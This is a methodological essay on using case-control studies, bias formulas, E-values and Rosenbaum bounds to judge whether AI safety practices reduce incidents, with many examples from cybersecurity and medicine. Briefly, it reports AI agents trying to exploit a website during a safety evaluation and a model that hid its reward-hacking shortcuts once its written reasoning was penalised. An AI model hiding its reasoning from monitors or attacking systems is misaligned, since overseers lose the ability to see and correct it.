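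Safety testing can produce incidents directly. In incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, AI agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, during a safety evaluation by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch's report did not name the models or their developers. If it had named them, a careless study could have counted the event as evidence that outside testing is associated with more incidents. Investigators should exclude events that happen during a test of the practice they are studying, or at least analyse them separately.

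### Failures that disappear from view

Some practices make failures harder to see, which makes r₁ smaller than r₀ and the practices look better than they are. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a model's written reasoning was accidentally subjected to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Written reasoning is the text in which the model works through a task before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

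Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the written reasoning would have made the penalty look very effective. Google also reported the unmentioned shortcuts, but an incident database doesn't include failures that nobody mentions. These were shortcuts during training, not incidents that harmed people, but a developer's practices could similarly hide failures without preventing them. For example, a company might train a customer service agent to stop admitting mistakes. Customers would complain less, even though just as many orders went wrong. If this halved the chance that a failure was recorded, the training would have an odds ratio of 0.5 despite having no effect on failures.

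Ordinary company policies can reduce the number of recorded incidents without reducing harm. A developer that deletes its logs quickly leaves less evidence that its system contributed to a harm, and former staff who have to sign non-disparagement agreements are probably less likely to talk to journalists. Investigators who compared such companies with more open ones might find that the secretive companies had fewer recorded incidents.

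### Choosing cases that are hard to miss

The bias is smaller for harms that almost always come to light. If the records contain at least 80% of the incidents in each group, r₁/r₀ must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. An observed odds ratio of 0.54 then means the true value is between about 0.43 and 0.67, before allowing for chance. If the records might contain only half the incidents in one group, the range widens to 0.27–1.08, and the practice might have no effect.

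A study could count only deaths, much as the North Carolina truck study used only crashes that killed someone or sent someone to hospital by ambulance. But a chatbot's part in a death can be harder to detect than a truck's part in a crash. A family may discover that a chatbot played a part in a suicide only if they can unlock the victim's phone. Counting only deaths would also leave few cases, and probably none for practices that mainly prevent financial losses or privacy breaches.

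Investigators could instead use only incidents that outsiders discovered. This would lose few cases, since Mumtaz and colleagues found that the organisation's own monitoring had detected just 24 of the 480 incidents they reviewed. Developers with good monitoring would then not look worse for finding more of their own failures. But monitoring could look more effective than it is, because if a developer finds a harmful failure first and quietly settles with the victims, outsiders may never hear of it.

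A second list of incidents could be used to estimate r₁/r₀ directly. Suppose a regulator held 100 mandatory reports from developers with outside testing and 100 from developers without it. If 80 of the first group and 40 of the second also appeared in the AI Incident Database, the ratio would be about 2, and dividing the observed 1.08 by 2 would recover the true 0.54. California's emergency services office might eventually be able to do this with its confidential reports, but an outside researcher could not. With so few reports, the ratio would be imprecise, and the corrected result would have to include that uncertainty. The comparison could correct for differences in publicity but not for a developer's failure to look for incidents, because an incident that nobody noticed would be missing from both lists.

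## Which hidden factors would distort the estimate for a practice?

Even if investigators had a complete list of serious incidents and matched every deployment by amount and type of use, developers that commission outside tests would still differ from those that do not. They may be richer or more careful, or they may build more dangerous systems. If the data do not record these differences, some will make a practice look better than it is and others will make it look worse.

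### How much one factor can change the odds ratio

The simplest case is a hidden factor that a deployment either has or lacks. Let g be the number by which the factor multiplies the risk of an incident. Call deployments with the practice adopters, and let p₁ be the share of adopters that have the factor and p₀ the share of non-adopters. If r is the risk for a non-adopter without the factor, the average risk among non-adopters is

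r(1 − p₀) + g × r × p₀ = r[1 + (g − 1)p₀]

The average risk among adopters has the same form, with p₁ in place of p₀, multiplied by the true effect of the practice. Dividing the second average by the first gives

observed ratio = true ratio × [1 + (g − 1)p₁] / [1 + (g − 1)p₀]

The fraction on the right is the bias. *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders* (VanderWeele and Arah, 2011) gives this formula for risk ratios and notes that it also works for odds ratios when the event is rare. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Regression Results to Unmeasured Confounders in Observational Studies* (Lin, Psaty and Kronmal, 1998) derives the same result and states that it also holds for matched studies.

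For example, suppose that permission to act without human approval quadruples the risk of an incident (g = 4). If 60% of the deployments with outside testing have this permission and 20% of the others do, the bias is

(1 + 3 × 0.6) / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 2.8 / 1.6 = 1.75

A true odds ratio of 0.54 would appear as about 0.94, so a useful test would seem to make hardly any difference.

Investigators who knew g and both shares could remove the bias by dividing the estimate and its confidence limits by 1.75. In the invented study of 200 pairs, the estimate of 0.54 (0.36–0.81) would become 0.31 (0.21–0.46). The corrected interval accounts only for chance, not for uncertainty about g and the two shares, which would usually be guesses. The formula also assumes that g is the same with and without the practice, which would be false if testing mainly made unsupervised agents safer.

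A factor that lowers the risk has a g below 1. If 60% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters have a factor that cuts their risk to a quarter, the bias is 0.55/0.85 = 0.65, and a useless practice would appear to lower the odds of an incident by 35%. When two hidden factors are unrelated within each group, their biases multiply. These two would give a combined bias of 1.75 × 0.65 = 1.13, so they would nearly cancel, but investigators could not assume that hidden factors would cancel in a real study.

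### Seven candidates

The directions in this table are informed guesses about outside testing before release. Other practices could have different ones.

| Hidden factor | How testing would probably look | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Worse for misuse, better for simple errors | Benchmark scores |
| Autonomy granted to the system | Worse | Permissions and tools in the logs |
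| Vulnerability of users | Worse or better | Age, subjects of conversations |
| Attractiveness to attackers | Worse | Attempted attacks |
| Money and staff | Better | Revenue, number of employees |
| Safety culture | Better | No good one |
| Commercial pressure | Better | Rivals' release dates |

More capable models tend to get more outside testing, partly because laws and codes of practice single them out. These models can also give more help with a cyberattack, so testing would look less useful against misuse than it is. For simple errors, such as an invented legal citation, testing may look more useful than it is, because better models probably make fewer of them. Capability is the easiest of the seven factors to measure, but investigators may struggle to find comparable systems. If outsiders have tested every model above a certain level of capability, no equally capable untested models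 are left for comparison. A regression could still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from weaker models.

Customers partly choose how much autonomy an agent has. An agent that can make payments on its own can do more damage than one that drafts emails, and a customer who wants an agent to make payments may take care to pick a well-tested model. Similarly, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues point out in *Herding Vulnerable Cats* that the security practices of web hosting companies' customers limit how much abuse the companies can prevent. Autonomy is fairly easy to measure for anyone with access to an agent's logs, which can show which tools it had and whether a person approved its actions.

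Users can differ in vulnerability even when investigators compare only conversations about a crisis. One user may be an isolated teenager and another an adult who already sees a therapist. Testing will look worse than it is if developers commission tests because many of their users are teenagers, and better than it is if the developers that test sell mainly to businesses, whose users are adults at work. Developers may know the age on an account, but people can lie about it, and few accounts contain a medical history. After a death, a lawsuit may reveal much about the victim, but investigators learn almost nothing comparable about the controls.

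Developers with more money can pay for outside tests and also for engineers who prevent harm in other ways, so a study may credit testing with the engineers' work. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *The drivers of cyber risk*, studied more than 100,000 cyber events and found that the financial sector faced more attacks than other sectors but suffered lower costs on average, which they attribute to proportionately greater spending on security. Revenue is awkward to adjust for because it reflects both a company's means of preventing harm and how much an attacker could gain.

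Safety culture is probably the hardest factor to measure, because it consists of many small habits. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security precautions, describes a sign of it among companies hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Of the companies that used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, 69% paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.52, about as large as the invented effect of outside testing. But there is no obvious way a second login step would help a company recover its files. The review suggests that companies with the extra step were better at security in general, and so better able to recover.

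Commercial pressure would have a similar effect. A company racing a competitor may skip outside testing and rush everything else too, so the tested releases would be the unhurried ones. The time between the end of training and release is an unreliable measure of haste, because outside testing takes time and could cause a long gap. Measuring pressure by rivals' release dates avoids this problem. Matching on date controls for pressure that affects the whole industry equally, but not for a deadline that one company has promised its investors.

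### Attackers prefer some targets

Cybersecurity researchers have already studied attractiveness to attackers, once with a large case-control study. Marie Vasek, John Wadleigh and Tyler Moore compared hacked web servers with a random sample of servers. *A scientific approach to fighting web-based cybercrime* (Moore, 2016) describes two groups of cases. In about 11,000 domains, criminals had redirected people who searched for medicines to other sites, such as unlicensed pharmacies. Roughly 30,000 others hosted phishing pages, which trick people into giving away passwords. The controls came from a sample of 210,000 .com domains.

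Servers running WordPress, a popular content management system, had 17 times the odds of the redirection attack and 4.4 times the odds of hosting a phishing page, compared with servers that had no such system. Up-to-date versions of WordPress were more common among the hacked servers than outdated ones, even though security experts recommend updating. Moore also lists 19 popular WordPress plugins, and for 14 of them the sites with the latest version had higher odds of being hacked. For one calendar plugin the odds ratio was 2.39.

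A likelier explanation for these figures is that criminals design attacks for the software versions they expect to meet most often, not that updating makes a website less safe. *Top10 Blowing Chunks* (2013), a discussion on a security mailing list, includes the argument that software three versions old is probably still vulnerable, but attackers have not tested their tools on it. It also includes a warning that old software gives no such protection against the most skilled attackers, who can adapt their tools as they go. Owners of busy, valuable sites may also be more likely to keep their software current.

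Updates after an attack cannot explain much of the pattern, because owners later updated fewer than 5% of the hacked WordPress sites, according to *Hacking is not random* (Vasek, 2014). Among the hacked sites, however, updating looked useful, because attackers returned to the updated ones only about half as often as to the rest. These sites had all attracted an attacker already, so they were probably more alike than hacked and unhacked sites in general. The result is still only an association, since an owner who installs updates after an attack may also change the passwords.

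Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, find the same problem in research on cyber harm more widely. Simple statistics can link higher security spending or more updates to more break-ins. When studies account for threat and exposure, security does help to explain which organisations attackers break into, especially if it is measured in several ways. Woods and Böhme treat the level of security as something researchers can't observe directly and must infer from such measures. A study of AI developers could treat safety culture the same way.

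Other security studies were less conclusive. DeKoven, Randall and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Security Practices and How They Impact Security*, monitored 15,291 computers on a university's residential network for six months. Few of the recommended practices were associated with a lower rate of compromise. The practices may not work very well, or the people who follow them may take more risks online. Di Tizio and Ngo, in *Are You a Favorite Target For Cryptojacking?*, applied the case-control design to websites that secretly used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. With only 53 cases, they found no statistically significant associations. For one type of server software, the odds ratio was about 1.6, with an interval of 0.76 to 3.37.

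AI systems that handle money or have many users would attract more attackers, and their developers would have more reason to pay for tests. Developers could count attempted attacks in their logs and match on the count. But the logs would include only detected attempts, so a developer with better detection would appear to be attacked more often.

### Practices adopted because of incidents

Companies often tighten their practices after something goes wrong. Suppose that monitoring has no effect, and that 40% of deployments have it, including 40% of those about to have an incident. After the incidents, half of the affected customers without monitoring install it. An investigator who records current practices will find monitoring in 70% of the cases and 40% of the controls:

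(70 / 30) ÷ (40 / 60) = 3.5

Useless monitoring appears to multiply the odds of an incident by 3.5.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues had this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which used a survey of 993 Israeli firms. Firms reported which of 20 precautions they used and whether they had to handle a cyberattack in the past 12 months, but not when they had adopted the precautions. After adjusting for revenue, number of employees, industry and use of cloud services, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. Those adjustments should have captured much of a firm's attractiveness to attackers.

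To get round the missing dates, Gandal and colleagues used another survey question, about security guidance that a government agency had issued in June 2017. They took full implementation of the guidance, which 384 firms reported, as a sign that a firm had been vigilant before the period in which they counted incidents. After adjustment, these firms had 1.24 more precautions than the others, and the published coefficients imply that their chance of an incident was 5.8 percentage points lower. Dividing 5.8 by 1.24 gives a reduction of 4.7 points per precaution. Economists call this the instrumental variable method. Vigilance is the instrument here, as a lottery for construction grants would be in a study of turn lanes.

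The estimate changed from harmful to protective, as one would expect if the precautions work and firms adopt them after attacks. But the evidence is fairly weak, with a 95% interval running from a reduction of about 10 points per precaution to an increase of about 1. The estimate also depends on vigilance preventing incidents only through the listed precautions. Employees of a vigilant firm may be quicker to recognise a suspicious email, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that benefit to the precautions. The researchers acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the guidance after an attack, which could bias the estimate in the other direction.

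Studies of American hospitals show a similar reversal. As Gandal and colleagues recount, Angst and others found that hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Kwon and Johnson accounted for timing and found that hospitals that had invested before any breach were less likely to have one later.

Recording each practice as it stood before the incident removes the simplest form of this bias, but earlier incidents can still distort the estimate. A developer that had a serious incident last year may have hired outside testers since, and its systems may still be riskier than average. The earlier incident is then the hidden factor in the formula. If having had one is associated with four times the risk, and 60% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters have had one, the estimate is again biased by a factor of 1.75.

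Earlier incidents are at least partly on record, so investigators could match on them. They should count only incidents from before the developer adopted the practice, because the practice may affect how many happen afterward.

A developer's expectation of an incident is harder to account for. A company that worries about a new agent may order extra tests before anything has happened, just as highway engineers put turn lanes at dangerous intersections. Its internal risk assessments may record these worries. An investigator with access to them could match releases that their developers had rated equally risky before testing, though one company's "high risk" may be another's "moderate".

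### Practices that come in bundles

Developers that follow one safety practice usually follow others. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from voluntary commitments the companies had made to the US government, mostly in 2023. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association focused on advanced AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

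The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69.0% against 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. This is nearly the same as comparing companies by Forum membership, because the seven were the six Forum members and Inflection, which scored only 36.7%. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had made public by the end of 2024, so the higher scores may partly reflect a habit of publishing. Companies without audio or image models also got credit for commitments on labelling such content, even though those commitments did not apply to them.

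Bundling can give a useless practice the credit for a useful one. Suppose that practice A does nothing and practice B halves the risk of an incident. If 90% of the deployments with A also have B, compared with 10% of those without A, the formula gives

(1 − 0.5 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.58

Practice A appears to cut the odds of an incident by 42%. Investigators who know about B can add it to the regression, but they will have little information to separate its effect from A's, because in roughly 81 of every 100 pairs where only one deployment has A, that deployment will also be the only one with B.

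Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, and only they got credit for red-teaming (attacking their own models to find flaws) that covered every risk named in the commitments. If they had fewer incidents than the other 14 companies, a comparison could not show which of the two practices was responsible, no matter how much incident data it included. Researchers would have to wait until some company adopted one practice without the other.

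The Israeli survey shows how practices adopted together can lead to conflicting claims. For large firms with high revenue that use cloud services and sell online, Gandal and colleagues estimate that six basic precautions, including strong passwords and encryption, reduce the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. They also estimate that having 18 precautions instead of 13 reduces it from 81% to 58%. Both results rest on the same 5.8-point gap between firms that had implemented the guidance and firms that had not. The data cannot show whether the whole gap is due to having all six basic precautions, as assumed in the first estimate, or to the total number of precautions, as assumed in the second.

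The researchers sensibly draw no conclusions about individual practices. An estimate for the whole bundle would be of limited use to a regulator who wanted to require a single practice, because companies that adopted that practice under pressure might not adopt the rest.

### Practices with a specific mechanism

Hidden factors are a smaller threat when a practice prevents one type of incident through a well-understood mechanism. With multi-factor authentication, a stolen password is not enough to log in. According to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, it reduced the risk of compromise for Microsoft accounts by 99%. On Google accounts, a version that uses the owner's device stopped 94% of phishing-based attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. People who turn on this protection may be more careful in other ways, but care alone is very unlikely to make an account 100 times safer. Although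 the data came from companies evaluating their own products, the mechanism makes a large effect plausible. The review argues more generally that correlations become reliable enough to act on when technical understanding supports them.

A hidden factor could imitate a practice's effect on one type of incident only if it acted on that same type. General carefulness or wealth should reduce many types, so investigators can check for such factors by looking at incidents the practice cannot prevent. Suppose that outside testing of how a chatbot responds to people in crisis has an odds ratio of 0.35 for self-harm and 0.65 for billing errors. The tests cannot prevent billing errors, so the 0.65 must come from something else. If that something affects both types of incident equally, the odds ratio for the effect of testing on self-harm is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Similarly, the truck study found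 that brake violations were associated with crashes in which the truck hit another vehicle but not with those in which another vehicle hit the truck.

This argument has limits, because a hidden factor can be as specific as the practice. A developer alarmed about suicides might commission tests, hire clinicians and add links to a helpline in the same month, and all of these would affect the same incidents. The mechanism may also matter less for a whole organisation than for a single account. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, companies with multi-factor authentication were 1.44 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim, the weakest result among 11 precautions. According to the review, this may be because companies apply the authentication inconsistently or because large companies face more skilled attackers.

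The argument is also least useful for practices that cover a whole company. A whistleblower policy might prevent almost any type of incident, and so might the safety culture that led the company to adopt it.

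## How strong must a hidden factor be to overturn a result?

Investigators use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the whole association. They can then judge whether a factor that strong is likely to exist, though they can never prove that no hidden factor distorts the odds ratio.

### Cornfield and factor X

Critics of early smoking research suggested that some unknown characteristic, X, caused lung cancer and also made people more likely to smoke. According to *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009), smokers had about 9 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues answered the critics by working out how common X would have to be among smokers to explain these differences.

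Their argument follows from the bias formula for a single hidden factor. If smoking is harmless, the observed ratio of risks comes entirely from X:

observed ratio = [1 + (g − 1)p₁] / [1 + (g − 1)p₀]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of smokers and non-smokers with X, and g is the number by which X multiplies the risk. The fraction cannot exceed p₁/p₀, however large g is, so X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The fraction cannot exceed g either, so X would also have to raise the risk at least ninefold. For heavy smokers both minimums rise to 60, so at most 1.7% of non-smokers could have X. Nobody could name a plausible candidate, and Cornfield and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone would find one.

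A hidden factor could much more easily explain the result of the invented study of 200 pairs. Its odds ratio for outside testing is 0.54, so untested deployments have 1.86 times the odds of a serious incident. To account for this whole difference, a hidden factor would have to be at least 1.86 times as common among untested deployments and multiply the risk by at least 1.86. These are minimum conditions, but several of the hidden factors that might distort an AI study could meet both.

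### Rosenbaum's bound for matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a version of this argument that also allows for chance. *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) describes it as a standard tool for matched studies.

Suppose that testing has no effect. In a discordant pair, write o₁ for the odds that the case had testing and o₀ for the odds that the control had it. Given that exactly one of them had it, the probability that it was the control is o₀/(o₀ + o₁), by the same algebra as in conditional logit. If the two odds are equal, this is 1/2. If a hidden factor can make them differ by at most a factor Γ (gamma), the probability is highest when o₀ = Γo₁:

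Γo₁ / (Γo₁ + o₁) = Γ / (1 + Γ)

In 65 of the invented study's 100 discordant pairs, only the control had testing. The table shows how often, in the worst case, a split at least this favourable would occur if testing had no effect.

| Γ | Highest probability that the control had testing | Chance of 65 or more in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 55% | 0.02 |
| 1.3 | 57% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.18 |
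| 2 | 67% | 0.68 |

The result loses significance at the one-sided 5% level when Γ is about 1.3. For example, Γ is about 1.3 if a hidden factor gives one deployment a 57% chance of having been tested and its partner a 50% chance.

The same calculation for three real studies uses the normal approximation that Rosenbaum (2002) gives in *Attributing Effects to Treatment in Matched Observational Studies*:

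| Association | Discordant pairs | Odds ratio | Γ at which significance is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and death from lung cancer | 110 and 12 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| Heavy drinking and injury | 15 and 3 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| *Helicobacter pylori* infection and heart attack | 91 and 67 | 1.4 | 1.04 |

The smoking data, which appear in lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, come from 36,975 pairs, each with one smoker and one non-smoker. The drinking study compared the hours before each patient's injury with the same hours on the previous day. Its odds ratio is high, but it has only 18 discordant pairs, so a fairly weak hidden factor is enough to make chance a possible explanation. The heart attack study compared patients with their siblings, and almost any hidden difference between patient and sibling would overturn its result.

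Rosenbaum also converts the bound into a minimum number of events caused by the exposure. Seventeen of the injuries followed heavy drinking. If there is no hidden bias, drinking caused at least 7 of them, at the one-sided 5% level. The minimum falls to 3 at a Γ of 1.5 and to zero at 2. By the same method, a lack of testing caused at least 15 of the 200 incidents in the invented study if there is no hidden bias, at least 6 if Γ is 1.2, and at least 1 if Γ is 1.3. This assumes that testing never causes an incident.

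The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden factor favours the control in every discordant pair. A real factor predicts incidents imperfectly. Suppose that a hidden safeguard multiplies the odds of testing by Λ and divides the odds of an incident by Δ. In a pair where only one deployment has the safeguard, that deployment is the control with probability Δ/(1 + Δ) and the tested one with probability Λ/(1 + Λ). If testing has no effect, the odds that the control is the tested one are then

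(ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ)

A safeguard that doubles the odds of testing and halves the odds of an incident produces a hidden bias of 1.25. To produce a bias of 1.3, it would have to change both odds by a factor of about 2.1.

Γ also has to be large enough to cover the most biased pair in the study. Fogarty and Hasegawa (2017) point out that when extreme bias is rare, this exaggerates how easily a hidden factor could overturn the result. If a developer ordered tests for one release because its engineers were alarmed, the pair containing that release could have a very high Γ while most of the others had a Γ near 1.

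### The E-value

Rosenbaum's Γ describes only how the hidden factor affects who has the practice. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced the E-value, which also covers the factor's effect on the outcome. It is the minimum strength of association, measured as a risk ratio, that a hidden factor would need with both the practice and the incident to explain the whole result.

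The bias formula shows where it comes from. Suppose that a hidden factor is a times as common among untested deployments as among tested ones and multiplies the risk by g. For given values of a and g, the bias is greatest when every untested deployment has the factor, along with a share 1/a of the tested ones. The formula then becomes

largest bias = ag / (a + g − 1)

To explain an observed ratio R, this has to be at least R. Setting a and g to the same value E and solving E²/(2E − 1) = R gives

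E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

If a ratio is below 1, the calculation uses its inverse. In the invented study, R is 1.86, so the E-value is 1.86 + √(1.86 × 0.86), or about 3.1. The confidence limit nearer to 1 is 0.81, which gives an E-value of about 1.8. A hidden factor whose two associations were both about 1.8 could therefore make the interval include 1. For a tripled crash risk, the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4.

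| Association | Ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and incidents (invented) | 0.54 (0.36–0.81) | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Out-of-service brake defects and crashes | 3.14 (1.34–7.36) | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Smoking and lung cancer | about 9 | 17.5 | |

The third row is VanderWeele and Ding's example, a case-control study that did not adjust for whether the mother smoked. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who used formula, the largest possible bias would be 4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1) = 1.6. The ratio after adjusting for smoking would still be at least 2.4.

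One association can be weaker than the E-value if the other is stronger. The formula applies to odds ratios when the outcome is rare, which VanderWeele and Ding define as below about 15%.

### Could a factor among AI developers be that strong?

VanderWeele and Ding write that in medicine and social science, twofold or threefold associations occur but are not particularly common, and that few factors are that strongly related to both the treatment and the outcome. By that standard an E-value of 3.1 looks fairly good, but there is little reason to think the standard holds for AI. Even in medicine it depends on the outcome. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) notes that some known risk factors for suicide multiply the risk by 5 or even 10.

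User mix could easily be strong enough. Suppose that 60% of untested deployments and 20% of tested ones are open to the public, and that public deployments have five times the risk because more of their users are vulnerable. The bias is

(1 + 4 × 0.6) / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 3.4 / 1.8 = 1.89

A useless test would then appear to have an odds ratio of 0.53, almost the same as in the invented study. Matching on the type of user would remove most of this bias, leaving only the part caused by differences in vulnerability within each type.

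Model capability could be as strong a hidden factor for incidents caused by simple errors. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of poor responses to people in crisis fell by a factor of 7.5 within 2025, so versions of one product can differ by much more than a factor of three. Testing is also concentrated among the most capable models. If 60% of untested deployments ran on an older model with four times the risk, and no tested deployment did, a useless test would appear protective, with an odds ratio of 1/2.8, or 0.36. Matching on date and adjusting for benchmark scores should help a lot, but it would be hard to show that the remaining confounding was weaker than 1.8.

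An odds ratio of 0.54 from a comparison between developers would therefore be weak evidence that testing prevents incidents. An odds ratio of 0.2 would be much more persuasive because its E-value is 9.5.

Investigators could replace some of this guesswork with data. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends naming the likely hidden factors and comparing the E-value with the associations of factors the study measured. For example, if agents with permission to make payments had six times the risk of other agents, a hidden factor with a threefold effect would seem plausible.

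### Negative controls

Investigators can also look for signs of hidden factors by using negative controls, which are pairs of a factor and an outcome with no known causal connection. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* explains that such pairs can reveal remaining bias.

For outside tests of a model's behaviour, the incident type could be a leak of chat logs from a badly secured database. These tests do not examine databases, but a careless or poorly funded company is more likely to have such a leak. An odds ratio well below 1 for leaks would suggest that money or safety culture also accounts for part of the association between testing and other incidents.

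The practice could be publishing how much energy a model's training used. Publishing this figure cannot stop a chatbot from harming anyone, but well-run companies may be more likely to publish it. Companies that publish may also test more, so the regression would have to include both publication and testing. If publication still had an odds ratio of 0.6, a hidden factor would be the most likely explanation.

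A negative control can detect a hidden factor only if that factor affects it. Leaks, for example, would reveal little about bias from differences in how vulnerable users are. The result can also be too imprecise to help. If 30 discordant pairs split 13 to 17, the odds ratio for leaks would be 0.76, with an interval of 0.37 to 1.57. That interval is compatible with no hidden bias and with enough to fully explain the main odds ratio of 0.54.

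Researchers sometimes add a positive control, an association they already know to be causal, to check that the study can find it. The size of known effects is rarely certain, but the association between multi-factor authentication and fewer account takeovers might be a suitable control because the protective effect is large.

### Critics of the E-value

Critics object that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio and contains no information about the actual hidden factors. VanderWeele and colleagues agree that it is only a transformation but reply that few people can do the conversion in their heads. They compare two imaginary studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with intervals of 1.04–1.33 and 1.12–1.24. Readers would probably treat the results as similar, but the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49.

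Ioannidis and others argue that a high E-value is falsely reassuring, because dozens of weak factors can add up to a strong one. Greenland and others worry that E-values can cast too much doubt on a result, because adjusting for age and sex may already remove much of the bias from related hidden factors. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, show that both can be right. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. They treated the result after adjustment for 14 recorded factors as the truth, then left factors out to see how the result changed.

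The true risk ratio was 1.15. The unadjusted estimate was 1.24, an error of 7%, and its E-value was 1.79. Together, the 14 factors had associations far above that E-value, at least 9.9 with painkiller use and 261 with the diagnosis. With these figures, the formula for the largest possible bias allows a true ratio as low as 0.13. The formula greatly exaggerated the error because it compares the most extreme combinations of factors, which hardly any patient has. After adjustment for five factors, the error was below 1%, but the formula still allowed a true ratio as low as 0.70.

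VanderWeele and colleagues suggested imagining the hidden factors grouped into a few broad categories, which makes the extremes milder. Sjölander and Greenland doubt that researchers can guess the strength of these imagined categories. They still consider the E-value useful when the concern is a single known factor.

Researchers do not seem to rely much on E-values when they judge confounding. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 516 E-values in 87 papers. The median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it likely.

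The dispute matters for AI because many hidden factors could plausibly affect a result at once. VanderWeele and Mathur write that researchers probably cannot get a reasonable estimate when three or four important known factors are unmeasured. A study of outside testing with no data on autonomy, users, money and safety culture would be in that position. With access to developers' logs and accounts, researchers could measure the first three, and the E-value would then be a more reasonable guide to how much safety culture might bias the result.

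### Errors that need less strength

VanderWeele and Ding state that the E-value does not assess measurement error or selection bias. For example, the E-value of 5.7 for brake defects does not help rule out that the crash itself damaged the brakes.

Uneven recording can distort a result more easily than a hidden factor can. To explain an odds ratio of 0.54, a hidden factor must have associations of about 3.1 with both testing and incidents. But a useless test would show the same odds ratio if incidents at tested deployments were 54% as likely to be recorded as others, or if developers that test were 1.86 times as willing as others to supply controls. If both errors occur together, a factor of 1.36 for each is enough.

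Rosenbaum's bound also treats the 100 discordant pairs as independent. If 30 of them came from one flawed model and were counted as a single pair, the association would no longer be significant, even at a Γ of 1.

Comparing whole developers avoids this problem, but the comparison remains sensitive to hidden factors. Without hidden bias, a perfect split between the four developers with outside testing and the other five has a one-sided p-value of 0.008. Suppose that those four also share a hidden factor that multiplies a developer's odds of commissioning tests by Γ. In Rosenbaum's model, the probability of this perfect split becomes

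Γ⁴ / (5 + 40Γ + 60Γ² + 20Γ³ + Γ⁴)

The denominator includes all 126 groups of four, each weighted by how many of its members have the hidden factor. The probability rises above 5% once Γ exceeds about 2.6. The four developers differ from the rest in so many other ways that a hidden factor of that strength is easy to imagine.

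## Which other designs could estimate the effect of a practice?

Instead of asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be, researchers can sometimes choose a comparison that the factor cannot distort. A deployment and the same deployment an hour earlier have the same owner, the same developer and mostly the same users. Four designs are worth considering for AI:

| Design | Hidden factors it removes | What it assumes | Data it needs | Main problem for AI |
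|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a unit with itself | Everything constant within the unit | The setting switches back and forth, with brief effects | Dated settings and activity before each incident | Most practices change once or never |
| Staggered adoption | Constant differences between developers, and trends they share | Without the change, all would have followed the same trend | Incidents and use over several years | New models arrive together with new practices |
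| Following a defined group | None, though equal tasks remove differences in use | The recorded factors capture all confounding | Complete logs for every unit | Serious incidents are rare |
| Random assignment | All of them, on average | One unit's safeguard does not affect other units | Control over who gets the safeguard | Nobody can assign company-wide practices |

### Comparing a deployment with itself

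Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, studied 699 drivers in Toronto who had a mobile phone and had been in a crash that damaged property but injured nobody. From phone bills, they checked whether each driver had used the phone in the ten minutes before the crash and in the same ten minutes of the previous day. This is a case-crossover study, a matched case-control study in which each case is its own control. Age, eyesight, personality and everything else that stays the same from one day to the next cannot confound the comparison.

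Before the crash, 170 drivers had used their phones. In the control period 37 had, and 13 of these had used them both times. That leaves 157 drivers who used the phone only before the crash and 24 who used it only the day before:

157 / 24 = 6.5

However, some people had not driven the day before, so they had less reason to make calls from a car. In a pilot survey of 100 people, 35% had not driven during the period in question. Redelmeier and Tibshirani therefore multiplied the estimate by 0.65, which gave 4.3, with an interval of 3.0 to 6.5.

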